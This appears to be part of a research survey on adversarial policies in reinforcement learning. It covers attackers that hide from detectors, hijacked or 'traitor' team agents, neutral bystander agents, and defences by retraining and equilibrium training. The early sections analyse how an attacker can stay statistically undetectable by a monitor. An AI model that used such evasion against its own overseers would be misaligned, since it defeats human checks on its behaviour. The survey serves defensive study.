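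In the 2023 paper, Kazari and colleagues also trained an attacker against their own detector. They call an attack "expectedly undetectable" if, for every observer and at every time step, the expected windowed score is at or above the alarm threshold. The attacker receives its usual reward plus a multiple of $z_t$, and the training raises the multiplier whenever the long-run average score is too low. They report that the detector limited how much damage such attacks could do. But the definition constrains only the average, so if the expected score is exactly at the threshold, random variation will push the score below it in roughly half of the matches, setting off an alarm each time. An attacker that must stay hidden every time needs a safety margin, which reduces the damage it can do.

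### Resembling an average player

Liu and colleagues limit how often the attacker acts. *Identity Concealment Games* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2021) instead considers what an opponent could infer about the attacker. A hostile player must win without revealing that it is hostile, while its opponent tries to tell it apart from an "average player", a fixed policy, known to both sides, that describes how non-hostile players behave. The average player sometimes wins by accident, so the hostile player tries to make its own win look accidental.

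Their measure is the KL divergence between the distribution of whole matches with the hostile player and the distribution with the average player. It equals the expected sum, over all steps, of the divergence between the two players' action probabilities:

$$KL = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s_t) \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s_t)}{\pi_{Av}(a \mid s_t)}\right]$$

The probability that $n$ matches by an average player would look like $n$ matches by the hostile one is roughly $e^{-n\,KL}$, so the opponent can tell the two apart more easily with every match. If the hostile player ever uses an action that the average player never takes, the divergence is infinite, because one such action is enough to identify the hostile player. A budget of 0.2, or even 0.001, allows the hostile player to use such actions.

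Karabag and colleagues require the hostile player to win with certainty and then minimize the divergence, which the opponent tries to maximize. They prove that an equilibrium exists in which both players' choices depend only on the current state, and show how to compute it by working backwards through the state values.

In the first example, the hostile player is a client that attacks a server by getting it to process two requests at once. Real clients sometimes do this too. When no work is in progress, a real client makes a request with probability 0.5. Just after the server accepts it, the client makes another with probability 0.1 or waits with probability 0.85. If it waits, it makes a second request one step later with probability 0.3. If the server accepts everything, a real client sends two requests back to back with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and sends them with a one-step wait between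 them with probability 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.13. An attacker that waits one step therefore produces a sequence that is about two and a half times as likely to come from a real client.

In simulations, a server that followed its equilibrium policy identified attackers much more accurately than one that accepted requests at random, because it could steer the interaction into states where attackers and real clients behave differently. An attacker that followed its own equilibrium policy was harder to identify than one that sent a request at every step.

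The other example is a chase on a street grid, where the evader must get six blocks ahead of its pursuer. At a clear intersection, an average driver speeds (moves two blocks at once) 20% of the time. The hostile evader speeds 35% of the time when the pursuer is two blocks behind and 51% when it is one block behind. At an intersection blocked by traffic, an average driver waits 80% of the time. The hostile evader waits 74% of the time if the pursuer is also stuck, and never waits if the pursuer can move.

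The evader deviates from the average driver mainly where it needs to. In the blocked state with the pursuer free to move, its policy is at a total variation distance of 0.8 from the average driver's, four times what a budget of 0.2 would permit. With the pursuer stuck, the distance is only 0.06. An attacker under Liu and colleagues' constraint has the same allowance in every state, so it lacks control in the few states where control matters most and has no incentive to behave normally in the rest.

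Training an adversary takes millions of time steps, and an attacker who practises against the real victim reveals itself. The other attacks avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker has a private copy of the game. Karabag and colleagues' algorithm instead learns the opponent's policy from recordings of matches between average players. The number of recordings it needs can grow exponentially. Its guarantee requires a multiple of $e^w$ matches, where $w$ is the sum of the equilibrium divergence, $\ln 2$ and the permitted error, divided by the permitted chance of losing. With an equilibrium divergence of 1, an error of 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing, $e^w$ is about 61 million.

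### When a deviation leaves no trace

*Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (Santi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker that can never be detected. A controller sends actions to an actuator, which is supposed to carry them out, but a compromised actuator may carry out different ones to lower the controller's reward. The controller observes every state but learns its average reward only at the end, so it has to judge from the sequence of states whether the actuator carried out the actions it was sent.

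If the controller can watch forever, the actuator escapes detection only if its deviations leave the probabilities of moving between states unchanged. It can still do harm undetected when two actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities but earn different rewards. In one example, an action that earns 5 and another that earns 4 both lead to the first of two states with probability 0.8. An actuator that replaces the first action with the second lowers the controller's reward by 1 per visit without changing the probabilities of the next states. More generally, the actuator can shift probability between actions whenever their effects on the next state cancel out, and a linear program finds the most harmful such shift. If no combination cancels, the actuator cannot deviate undetected. Similarly, attacks that alter what the victim observes can use false observations that follow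 normal-looking dynamics, and *Illusory Attacks* (2022) describes these attacks as undetectable even with large budgets.

An attacker that acts for only a short time can alter the state transitions more without being detected. Santi and colleagues show that if the controller keeps its false alarms below a fixed rate, the chance of missing the attack falls roughly as $2^{-nD}$ after $n$ steps, where $D$ is the average divergence, in bits, between the normal and the altered state transitions.

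To apply this formula to the attack budget, suppose a benign opponent leads to state A with probability 0.8 and state B with probability 0.2, whatever the current state, and the attacker would reverse these odds. At a budget of 0.2, the probabilities become 0.68 and 0.32, and $D$ is 0.052 bits per step. The chance of missing the attack is roughly 3% after 100 steps and about one in 70 million after 500, the length of a long match in You Shall Not Pass. A real sumo wrestler would do worse than this ideal observer because it has no exact model of its opponent and would have to learn one from many normal matches, over far more than two states.

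## Attacks in games with many agents

In a two-player game such as sumo, an attacker has one opponent and can watch it throughout the match. In a game with many agents, an attacker may see only some of the others at any moment and may have to coordinate several agents of its own. It may also play as the victims' enemy, their teammate or a bystander.

As in the two-player case, agents with fixed policies become part of the environment, however many there are. An attacker that controls one agent therefore faces a single-agent problem with partial observations. An attacker that controls several must train a team in which each agent adapts to teammates whose behaviour keeps changing. The number of joint actions also multiplies with each added agent, so three agents with ten actions each have 1,000 joint actions.

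Researchers usually let the agents share information during training and act on their own observations afterwards. In QMIX, a popular algorithm of this kind, each agent has its own network for estimating the value of its actions, and a mixing network combines these values into an estimate for the whole team. Raising one agent's value never lowers the team's estimate, so each agent can pick its own best action.

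### An enemy team that sees only part of the game

In *SUB-PLAY*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) train a team of prey to escape from a team of predators whose policies are fixed. The game, Predator-prey, is set in a flat simulated arena with obstacles, where the predators are slower than the prey and have to cooperate to collide with them. The predators observe everything, but the prey's view is limited in one of three ways: each predator is invisible to them with some probability, they can see only up to a certain distance, or a forest hides whoever is inside it. The forest appears in a second game, World Communication, which also adds food for the prey and a lead predator that directs the others.

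Prey that see three predators need to behave differently from prey that see none, so SUB-PLAY trains a separate policy for each case:

1. For $N$ predators, set up $N+1$ subgames, one for each number of predators that a prey might see. Each subgame has its own policy and its own store of experience.
2. Play against the frozen predators, and file each step under the number of predators visible at the time.
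3. Copy some of the steps into the stores of other subgames.
4. Train each policy on its own store, and keep a new version only if it does better in test games than the best one so far.
5. During the attack, each prey counts the predators it can see and uses the matching policy.

The copying is there because some subgames are rare. In one setting with three predators, the prey saw none of them in 4% of steps, one in 8%, two in 24% and all three in 65%. The policy for seeing none would have very little to learn from. Let $q_k$ be the share of steps that belong to subgame $k$, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of these shares. SUB-PLAY copies a step from subgame $j$ to subgame $k$ with probability

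$$\begin{cases}(\lambda - q_k + \sigma)^{|j-k|/\sqrt{N+1}} & \text{if } q_k \le \lambda\\[2pt] \sigma^{|j-k|/\sqrt{N+1}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

limited to between 0 and 1. Ma and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5. In the example $\sigma$ is about 0.24, so a step with one visible predator enters the store for none with probability 0.84, and a step with three visible predators enters it with probability 0.59. A step with no visible predators enters the well-stocked store for three with probability only 0.12. Rare subgames therefore receive the most copies, mainly from subgames similar to their own.

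Ma and colleagues scored the predators on how often they caught the prey and how often they collided with them. SUB-PLAY cut this score to 52% of its value against simple scripted prey when predators were invisible at random, 56% when the view was short and 59% when the forest hid them. These reductions were 32%, 27% and 50% larger than those of the baseline attack, which they ran with a multi-agent algorithm in place of PPO. SUB-PLAY also compared well with two attacks that had more information. The value-difference attack received the predators' actual rewards, and the curriculum attack trained against six earlier versions of the predators, much like the curriculum used against KataGo. Across 100 settings, SUB-PLAY had the lowest catch rate in 65, the curriculum attack in 22, the value-difference attack in 11 and the baseline in 2.

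The table shows what each part of the method contributes when two prey face three predators. The figures are catch rates in percent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Version | Each predator hidden 25% of the time | Short view | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline attack | 78 | 73 | 72 |
| Subgames only | 83 | 77 | 84 |
| Subgames and copying | 62 | 70 | 69 |
| Subgames and keeping the best version | 73 | 74 | 56 |
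| All three (SUB-PLAY) | 58 | 56 | 49 |

Subgames alone make the attack worse, presumably because they spread the same experience over four policies. With copying, the attack clearly beats the baseline only in the first column. Much of the remaining gain comes from keeping the best version of each policy, which any attack could do. Ma and colleagues did not include a baseline attack that also did this, so the table probably overstates how much the subgames help.

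It is also unclear how much seeing the predators helps the prey. In the same two-against-three setting, the predators caught prey with a full view in 63% of episodes and prey that never saw them in 64%, compared with about 90% for scripted prey. On video, the trained prey run to the edge of the map at top speed, stay there and dodge, which may just be a good way for a fast agent to avoid a slow one. But it did not help against scripted predators, which caught these prey slightly more often than they caught scripted prey (31% against 26% in one setting).

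SUB-PLAY took 25 to 46 minutes to train on average, about twice as long as the baseline attack but only 2.4% of the predators' training time. An attacker can save time by grouping subgames. With eight predators, for example, it could train one policy for when it sees up to two of them, one for three to five, and one for six or more. Ma and colleagues mention drone swarms and legged robots as possible targets, but they tested the attack only in the two simulated games.

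### A traitor in the team

An attacker facing a cooperative team has no opponent to control, but might take over one of the team's members. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. Unlike the two-player StarCraft II matches described earlier, these battles have no bases or economy. Lin and colleagues used a map where two Stalkers (ranged units) and three Zealots (melee units) fight an identical enemy team.

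The attacker can only alter what one Stalker observes, so the attack has two steps. It first uses reinforcement learning to train an adversarial policy for the Stalker, which minimises the team's total reward while its four teammates keep their usual policies. It then looks for a small change to the Stalker's observation that makes the Stalker's own network choose the action this policy recommends. Some harmful actions are hard to induce, so one version of the first step penalises actions that the Stalker's network rates far below its highest-rated action.

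This attack cut the team's win rate from 98.9% to 0%. The changes to the observation added up to 8.3 on average, across 96 features that each range from −1 to 1. They lowered the team's reward by 10.62, almost as much as controlling the Stalker directly did (10.65). The hijacked Stalker usually hid until its team was nearly beaten and then walked towards the enemy to be killed. Lin and colleagues occasionally saw it lure some teammates along.

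Attacks published in 2026 still change the observations of hijacked agents. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same map and also targets one Stalker. Over ten random seeds, it lowered the team's reward and win rate more than several general attacks, including PA-AD. The attack by Zhu and colleagues accounts for teammates compensating, but limits each teammate's adjustment to a multiple of its normal action noise, so the attacker does not plan for corrections that the teammates' policies would hardly ever make.

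In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), the attacker completely controls one agent's actions (an attack budget of 1) and tries to steer the rest of the team. "Minority influence" is a term from social psychology for a few people changing the behaviour of a larger group.

The attack starts from mutual information, which measures how much the adversary's action reveals about a teammate's next action. It equals the uncertainty about the teammate's action when the adversary's action is unknown, minus the uncertainty once it is known. Li and colleagues point out that an adversary can increase this measure without harming anyone, by acting so that its teammates' responses are easy to predict. They therefore drop the second part. Maximizing the first part alone would push teammates towards acting at random, and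 random actions are not necessarily the worst ones, so they replace randomness with a specific target action for each teammate. The adversary's reward at each step is

$$r_t = r_{\alpha,t} - \lambda \sum_i \big\|\bar p_i - \mathbf{1}(a^{\tau}_i)\big\|_1$$

Here $r_{\alpha,t}$ is the ordinary reward for harming the team, $\lambda$ is a weight, and $\bar p_i$ is the predicted distribution over teammate $i$'s next action, averaged over the actions the adversary might take. The vector $\mathbf{1}(a^{\tau}_i)$ has a 1 for the target action and 0 for every other action. Suppose a teammate would attack with probability 0.5, retreat with 0.3 and wait with 0.2, and the target is to retreat. The penalty is 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.4. The penalty is always twice the probability that the teammate does something other than the target, so it depends only on how likely the target is.

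A second learning agent, the targeted adversarial oracle, chooses the targets. Training repeats four steps:

1. Play a batch of games against the fixed teammates, with the oracle naming a target for each teammate at every step.
2. Train the prediction network on the actions that the teammates took.
3. Update the oracle with PPO on the ordinary reward $r_{\alpha,t}$.
4. Update the adversary with PPO on the reward that includes the penalty.

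The attacker needs the full game state during training, but afterwards the adversary acts on its own observations without the oracle.

As printed, step 3 has a gap. The adversary doesn't observe the targets, so they don't affect the games in the current batch. They affect only the penalty, and through it the adversary's behaviour in later batches. PPO evaluates each target using the rewards that followed it in the same batch. Those rewards would have been the same with any other target, so they can't distinguish good targets from bad ones. The penalty has a similar weakness. Because $\bar p_i$ averages over the adversary's possible actions, the penalty at a given step hardly depends on the adversary's action at that step. Li and colleagues found that the attack performed worse without the targets, so their code may differ from the printed algorithm.

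Li and colleagues tested the attack on six StarCraft battles and six tasks in which several agents share control of one simulated robot's joints. In 10 of the 12 tasks, it did better than the baseline attack, the action-deviation attack, the value-difference attack and an attack designed for teams. In a battle of ten marines against eleven, the nine honest marines split into two groups that reached the enemy at different times, and shot at different enemies instead of concentrating their fire. The attack often did worse than the baseline when it used the full mutual information as the bonus, as their argument predicts.

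Li and colleagues also ran what they believe is the first real-world test of an adversarial policy. Ten small wheeled robots had learned in simulation to gather in one place, and one of them became the adversary, rewarded for keeping the robots far apart. Over ten runs of each attack, their adversary scored 5.43 points higher than the best rival, a statistically significant difference. With the rival attacks, the adversary drove away and the other nine robots gathered as usual, but with Li and colleagues' attack, one of the nine joined the adversary instead. This is a modest success, but it is direct evidence that the adversary influenced another robot.

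### A bystander

To take over a team member, an attacker must hack it or have a place on the team. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Peng, Zheng and colleagues, assumes instead that the attacker can add agents that belong to no side, such as extra cars on a public road. These neutral agents don't take part in the victims' task, but the victims observe them and share space with them.

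A neutral agent has no wins to maximize, and the victims' rewards may be private, so the attacker can use neither the baseline reward nor the value difference. Peng and colleagues instead reward the neutral agents when the victims fail, which anyone can observe at the end of the match. The reward at the last step is large if the victims failed and zero if they succeeded.

A single reward at the end gives the attacker little guidance, so two ways of adding rewards during the game were considered. One uses "failure paths", the ways a task can go wrong, such as damage to the victims or delay. At every step, the attacker measures progress along each path and sums the measurements, using weights set by hand for each task. This requires seeing the whole game at every step, which a bystander usually can't do.

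The alternative is to learn the intermediate rewards with an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory of what it has seen. At each step, the LSTM $M$ reads what the neutral agents observe, $o_t$, and outputs an estimated reward. It trains to make its estimates add up to the final reward $R$:

$$L = \Big(R - \sum_t M(o_t)\Big)^2$$

If the victims fail and $R$ is 10, but the estimates add up to 7, the loss is $(10 - 7)^2 = 9$. Many different sets of estimates would add up to 10 in one match, but over many matches the network can reduce its loss only by giving more reward to observations that tend to come before failures. QMIX then trains the neutral agents on these estimates.

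This version does not use the failure paths, because $R$ contains only the outcome. Its objective is therefore close to that of the baseline attack, except that it rewards the victims' failure instead of the adversary's win. The new part is the LSTM's estimate of which moments led to the failure.

The table gives the victims' win rates in percent. The StarCraft battles include one to three neutral agents, and each driving scenario includes three.

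| Scenario | Victims' task | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1m | One marine against one | 100 | 4 |
| 1c_vs_30zg | One Colossus against 30 Zerglings | 100 | 10 |
| 8m | Eight marines against eight | 95 | 8 |
| MMM | A mixed team of ten against ten | 96 | 0 |
| Highway | Three cars on a straight road | 100 | 12 |
| Intersection | One car at a crossing | 72 | 28 |

Peng and colleagues write that the attack lowers every win rate to at most 10%, but the two driving results in their table are higher. They also compared the learned rewards with a traditional reward model that follows the baseline attack. The learned rewards lowered the victims' win rate by about 80 points in both 8m and MMM, while the traditional model lowered it by 20 and 15. The drops were about 90 and 25 points on the highway, and 45 and 30 at the intersection. In a harder battle, six Hydralisks against eight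 Zealots, both reward models lowered the win rate by about 90 points, because the victims had little margin for error and even a crude attack was enough. On 8m with two neutral agents, training took 2 million episodes with the learned rewards and 18 million with the traditional ones. Adding more neutral agents made the attack stronger.

The results don't show how the neutral agents cause the failures. A neutral marine might confuse a victim, as the collapsing blocker did in 2019, or just stand in the way. The StarCraft victims had trained alongside neutral units that behaved randomly, so the mere presence of such units should not have confused them. Similarly, three hostile cars could force a driver to stop without exploiting any weakness in its policy, and Peng and colleagues do not break the driving failures down into collisions and delays. Hiding the neutral agents from the victims would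 help distinguish these explanations.

### Influence or a missing ally

Peng and colleagues also criticize the attack by Li and colleagues. When an attacker takes over a member of a team, the team loses an ally and gains an enemy. The victims may fail because the adversary misleads them or because they are one agent short, and Peng and colleagues argue that the experiments don't distinguish the two. They report that making a single team member act randomly severely raised the failure rate in their own tests, but they give no figures.

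Lin and colleagues had published such figures five years earlier. Before testing changes to the observations, they controlled the Stalker directly in several ways and played 500 games with each method.

| How the Stalker acts | Team's average reward | Team's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Always the action its own network rates lowest | 10.52 | 1.0% |
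| Policy trained to minimize the team's reward | 9.39 | 0% |

A Stalker that acts at random causes 96.4 points of the 99.8-point drop in win rate and 84% of the drop in reward, so the objection is largely right for this team and map. The map is also poorly suited to detecting influence, because a fight between two equal teams of five leaves almost no margin for error. Random behaviour alone cuts the win rate to 3%, and a cleverer traitor can't lower it much further.

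A better experiment would use a team that can still perform well after losing a member. It would compare the trained traitor with a teammate that acts randomly, one that stands still and one that is missing from the start, keeping the same frozen policies for all other agents. A masking test, which freezes the teammates' observations of the traitor, could then isolate the traitor's influence on them. If masking restored the team's performance to the level it reaches with a missing ally, the traitor must have been misleading its teammates.

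Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, came close to comparing a traitor with a missing ally. They trained a traitor in a battle of eleven marines against eleven, and the team's win rate fell from 100% to 6% with one training algorithm and to 0% with another. They note that teams of ten marines beat eleven almost every time in the original version of the map, so a team with a traitor does much worse than a team with one fewer marine. This suggests that the traitor influences the rest of its team, since a team can win without one marine. But the teams of ten had trained as ten, and a team that trained as eleven may cope less well when one of its members stops fighting.

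Li and colleagues did not run a control with a random teammate or a missing teammate. Their comparison with four rival attacks is a partial substitute. Each rival attack also removes an ally from the team, so the advantage over them cannot come from the missing ally alone. The comparison still doesn't show how much of the total damage is due to influence.

*CuDA2* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by adding traitors to a complete team. The victims had learned to win nearly every battle of six marines against six. Chen and colleagues then added one, two or three traitors to their side, and did the same with a team of eight. The traitors cannot shoot the victims, but they can bump into them and push them out of formation. The victims still have all their allies, and the enemy has extra targets to shoot at.

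The traitors' reward is the negative of the victims' reward plus a curiosity bonus based on random network distillation, following Gong and colleagues. The prediction error $e(s)$ is large when the victims stand in unfamiliar positions, and the bonus is the change in this error from one step to the next, $\gamma e(s_{t+1}) - e(s_t)$. Over a match these terms cancel, leaving only $-e(s_0)$ if the error at the end counts as zero, so every strategy earns the same total bonus from the same starting position. The bonus can therefore speed up learning without changing which attack scores best, whereas a plain curiosity bonus with a fixed weight can change it. In practice the cancellation is only approximate, because the error network learns a little between steps.

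Chen and colleagues compared these traitors with extra teammates that stood still or moved randomly, and with traitors trained without the bonus. Their traitors lowered the victims' win rate the most, and the advantage over traitors trained without the bonus was clearest with two or three traitors. The paper reports these results only as curves. On video, the traitors collide with the victims at the start and then move back and forth at the edge of the victims' view, while traitors trained without the bonus tend to run away. The controls show that the trained behaviour lowers the win rate, since idle and random extras are just as new to the victims. They don't show whether the collisions or the movements at the edge of view matter more, because a marine pushed out of formation is worse off whether or not it can see what pushed it.

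## What happens when the victim is retrained

In every attack described so far, the victim's policy stayed fixed. A developer who notices an agent losing can train it further, and the result helps show what the attack exploited. If the losses stop for good, the attack exploited an isolated flaw, but if a new attacker soon wins again, that flaw was one symptom of a broader weakness that retraining did not remove.

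### Training against the adversary that won

Gleave and colleagues continued training the released runner from You Shall Not Pass against the frozen adversary. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But the runner faced no other opponent during this extra training, and it forgot how to play against a normal blocker.

Gleave and colleagues trained a second runner against either the adversary or the normal blocker, chosen at random at the start of each match. It resisted the adversary about as well as the first retrained runner and kept most of its skill against the normal blocker, which won 57% of matches against it, up from 48% against the original runner. They suggest that the original runner relies on features that help against normal opponents but are easy for an adversary to manipulate.

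Then they trained new adversaries against both retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first adversary had. The first one made the runner fall without touching it, while the new ones lay prone and tripped it.

The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so it could have been tripped all along, and the first attack had found a strategy that was easier to learn. Gleave and colleagues find the change in strategy encouraging, because retraining seems to have removed the runner's weakness to confusion and forced the attacker to make physical contact. The evidence is one round of retraining for one runner in one game. They propose scaling up the defence by adding new agents to a pool of opponents throughout training, and by training for long periods against each fixed opponent.

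Wu and colleagues measured more precisely how much victims forget when retrained. They retrained their two victims on matches against their own adversary, which tries to push the victim away from its normal actions. The retrained victims won more than 95% of matches against it in both You Shall Not Pass and Pong. Against regular agents trained through self-play, the retrained runner won 16.3% of its matches on average, and the Pong player won 41.4%. The original runner had won about half of its matches against a normal blocker, so retraining cut its win rate against regular opponents by roughly two thirds.

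The runner's results against the regular agent ranged from 6% to 25%, while the Pong player's ranged only from 40% to 44%. Retraining may hurt the Pong player less because an adversarial paddle still has to return the ball, so matches against it resemble ordinary ones. The runner learns very little about facing a standing blocker by training against one on the floor.

Wu and colleagues suspected that the forgetting occurred because none of the retraining matches involved a regular opponent. They also point out that the forgetting gives an attacker time, since a developer cannot retrain after every lost game. Retraining takes a great many matches, and the new version has to remain good against everyone else. Wu and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the retrained victims, so the 95% shows only that the victims had learned to handle one opponent.

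### Mixing in ordinary matches

Guo and colleagues confirmed the suspicion by retraining the victims of their value-difference attack on equal numbers of adversarial and normal matches. The table shows how often each victim beat a regular agent before and after retraining.

| Game | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 12% | 12% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 60% | 59% |
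| Sumo Humans | 75% | 81% |
| Sumo Ants | 34% | 41% |
| StarCraft II | 46% | 83% |

Retraining against the mixture of opponents avoided the drop in ordinary performance in all five games. In StarCraft II, the victim became much better at ordinary play. This fits the earlier evidence that the StarCraft adversary wins mostly by playing well, since learning to beat a strong player should also help the victim against others.

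Guo and colleagues then varied the share of adversarial matches from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. A higher share generally made the victim more robust but worse against regular agents. In both You Shall Not Pass and Kick and Defend, even a 10% share improved robustness. No single share was best for every game, so a developer would have to search for the best one in each game.

They also hardened a second set of victims against the baseline attack and played both sets against the value-difference adversary. If the two attacks exploit the same weakness, a defence against one should also work against the other. The table gives the share of matches that each victim won or drew against the value-difference adversary.

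| Game | Original victim | Hardened against the baseline attack | Hardened against the value-difference attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 26% | 35% | 68% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 30% | 86% | 93% |
| Sumo Humans | 63% | 71% | 90% |
| Sumo Ants | 97% | 91% | 98% |
| StarCraft II | 2% | 4% | 89% |

In You Shall Not Pass, hardening the victim against the baseline attack also protected it almost completely against the value-difference attack, so the two attacks probably exploit much the same weakness. In StarCraft II, the same hardening gave almost no protection against the value-difference attack, but a victim hardened against that attack won or drew 99% of its matches against the baseline adversary. Consistent with these results, the two adversaries produced similar activations in the victim's network in most of the MuJoCo games but very different ones in StarCraft II.

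The Kick and Defend result is less certain. The original victim won 14% of games against the same adversary in the blinding test and 26% here, so the rise to 35% after retraining may mean little.

Sumo Ants is the exception, where retraining can't help. The victim already avoided losing in 97% of matches but won only 15%, because the adversary forced draws by jumping out of the arena. Retraining did not change the victim's robustness, whatever the share of adversarial matches. A developer would have to change the rule that scores this jump as a draw.

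The adversaries in these tests had trained against the original victims, so the 89% in StarCraft II measures resistance to an old attack and may overstate how well the hardened victim would do against a new one. Guo and colleagues tried varying the victim's play without retraining it. Their victim picked one of two self-play policies at random before each game, and their attack still worked.

### An attacker that learns faster than the victim

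Retraining the victim and the attacker in turn can fail, as Liu and colleagues show with rock-paper-scissors. If the victim always plays rock, the attacker switches to paper. The victim then switches to scissors, the attacker to rock, and the cycle never ends. At each stage the victim plays only one move, so its exploitability stays at 1. Adjusting both players in small steps at equal speed, either simultaneously or alternately, also failed to bring exploitability close to zero.

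Their remedy is to let the attacker learn much faster than the victim. In the ideal version, the attacker computes a full best response to the current victim, and the victim then takes one small step to do better against it. If the victim plays rock 50%, paper 30% and scissors 20% of the time, the attacker's best response is paper. With a step size of 0.1, the victim moves to 40%, 30% and 30%, and its exploitability falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The victim then circles the equilibrium at a distance set by the step size, so smaller steps bring it closer.

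An exact best response is too expensive in a large game, so the practical version replaces it with a fast learner:

1. Start with random policies for the victim and the attacker.
2. Adjust the attacker's policy to lower the victim's value, using a large learning rate.
3. Adjust the victim's policy to raise its own value, using a much smaller learning rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $T$ rounds.
5. Choose one of the victim policies from these rounds at random, with a probability proportional to the victim's learning rate at the time.

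The victim's policy changes little in each round, so the attacker stays close to a best response without computing one. Both updates can use PPO. If the attacker has a limited attack budget $\epsilon_\pi$, it shares control with a benign policy $\hat\pi_\alpha$ as before.

The guarantee concerns the victim's result against its worst possible attacker:

$$\text{Expl}(\pi_\nu) = -\min_{\pi_\alpha} V_\nu\big(\pi_\nu,\; (1-\epsilon_\pi)\hat\pi_\alpha + \epsilon_\pi \pi_\alpha\big)$$

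At full control this equals the exploitability defined at the start, apart from a constant. Liu and colleagues prove that for any chosen error $\delta$, suitable learning rates and enough rounds give

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{Expl}(\pi_\nu^t) \;\le\; \min_{\pi_\nu}\text{Expl}(\pi_\nu) + \delta$$

On average over training, the victim is within $\delta$ of the most robust policy. This result holds over the whole space of policies, whereas most similar results guarantee only a local optimum. The attacker always tries to minimize the victim's reward, so the original game need not be zero-sum.

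The theorem requires slow training. It sets the victim's learning rate in proportion to $\delta^8$ and the attacker's in proportion to $\delta^4$, where $\delta$ is the error. Ignoring other constants, an error of 0.1 makes the attacker's rate 10,000 times the victim's. The number of rounds in the proof grows as $1/\delta^{10}$, so halving the error multiplies that number by about a thousand.

For the version with an exact best response, Liu and colleagues state that the number of rounds grows as $1/\delta^2$. This is probably too optimistic. Their proof bounds the victim's remaining possible gain by the square of a gradient, but when the gradient is small, its square is too small to be a valid bound. With the unsquared gradient, the same argument gives $1/\delta^4$, which is still polynomial, so the main claim still holds.

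Two conditions matter more in practice. The proof covers tabular policies, which store a separate probability for every action in every state, but not neural networks. It also requires a bounded mismatch coefficient, which compares how often play visits each state, when one side plays a best response, with how often games start there. If games always begin from the same position, as in Go, the coefficient is infinite as soon as play reaches another position, and the proof guarantees nothing. The guarantee is more useful when games start from many varied positions.

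Kuhn poker has only three cards, so the victim's exploitability can be computed exactly. The victim that trained against exact best responses converged fastest, ended with the lowest exploitability and varied least between runs. Training with two learning rates did nearly as well when the rates were far enough apart, and it beat training at a single rate.

The theorem does not cover the RoboSumo experiments, because the wrestlers have continuous states and neural network policies. With equal learning rates, the victim's score swung up and down during training, but with two different rates it settled quickly. Liu and colleagues then froze the trained victims and trained new PPO attackers against them at budgets of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Victims trained at two rates held these attackers to lower scores than did victims trained at a single rate, by self-play or by fictitious play, which trains against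 an average of the opponent's past behaviour. They were also more robust when the testing budget differed from the training budget.

Gleave et al. also trained new adversaries against their retrained runners, whereas Wu et al. and Guo et al. tested their retrained victims only against old ones. The RoboSumo test uses PPO, the simplest attack available. An attacker with an exploration bonus or a model of the victim might find weaknesses that PPO missed.

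### Training both sides towards an equilibrium

In *PATROL*, Guo and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium instead. Write $V(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for the first player's value in a zero-sum game. At an equilibrium $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$,

$$V(\pi_1, \pi_2^*) \;\le\; V(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) \;\le\; V(\pi_1^*, \pi_2)$$

for every alternative $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. The right half is the defence. Whatever policy an attacker trains, the first player never gets less than it gets at the equilibrium, so a developer could release $\pi_1^*$ without knowing which attack to expect.

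PATROL searches for such a pair as follows:

1. Create several policies for each side. The main experiments use two.
2. For each policy, find the opponent in this pool that does best against it.
3. Train the policy against that opponent with PPO for a fixed number of updates.
4. Update the network that estimates the players' values, and return to step 2.
5. At the end, play all the policies against one another and keep the strongest on each side.

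The theorem guarantees that the final pair is an approximate equilibrium, with an error that shrinks as more games are used to estimate the values. It assumes a limited learning rate, a smooth value function and a two-player zero-sum game in which both players act at the same time. It therefore doesn't cover Go and poker, where players take turns, or team games.

Each PATROL update narrows the gap between the results of the two strongest opponents, but the next round may select different opponents, and the gap can then widen again. This weakens the argument for convergence. The stronger of two candidates may also be far weaker than the strongest possible attacker. In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose two pooled opponents both play paper does best by always playing scissors, which loses every game to an opponent who always plays rock. The case for PATROL therefore depends largely on its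 experiments.

In seven small two-player games with known equilibria, PATROL reached the equilibrium every time, while none of the four rival methods settled on a stable policy for more than 5 of the 14 players. In six larger games, including StarCraft II, Guo and colleagues used the baseline attack and the action-deviation attack to train new adversaries against the trained victims. On average, neither attack had a higher win rate than the opponent PATROL had trained alongside the victim. Against self-play victims, the baseline attack did exceed that win rate. In Sumo Ants, the methods were hard to tell apart because attacks rarely succeed in that game.

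The defence did not weaken ordinary play. In Kick and Defend, a released agent won 12% of its matches against a PATROL opponent and 52% against a self-play opponent. In You Shall Not Pass, the figures were 13% and 28%.

A guaranteed minimum win rate can still be low. When the two final PATROL policies for You Shall Not Pass played each other, one side won only 24% of matches. If this pair is an equilibrium, that side's guaranteed win rate is 24%. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot promise any particular win rate.

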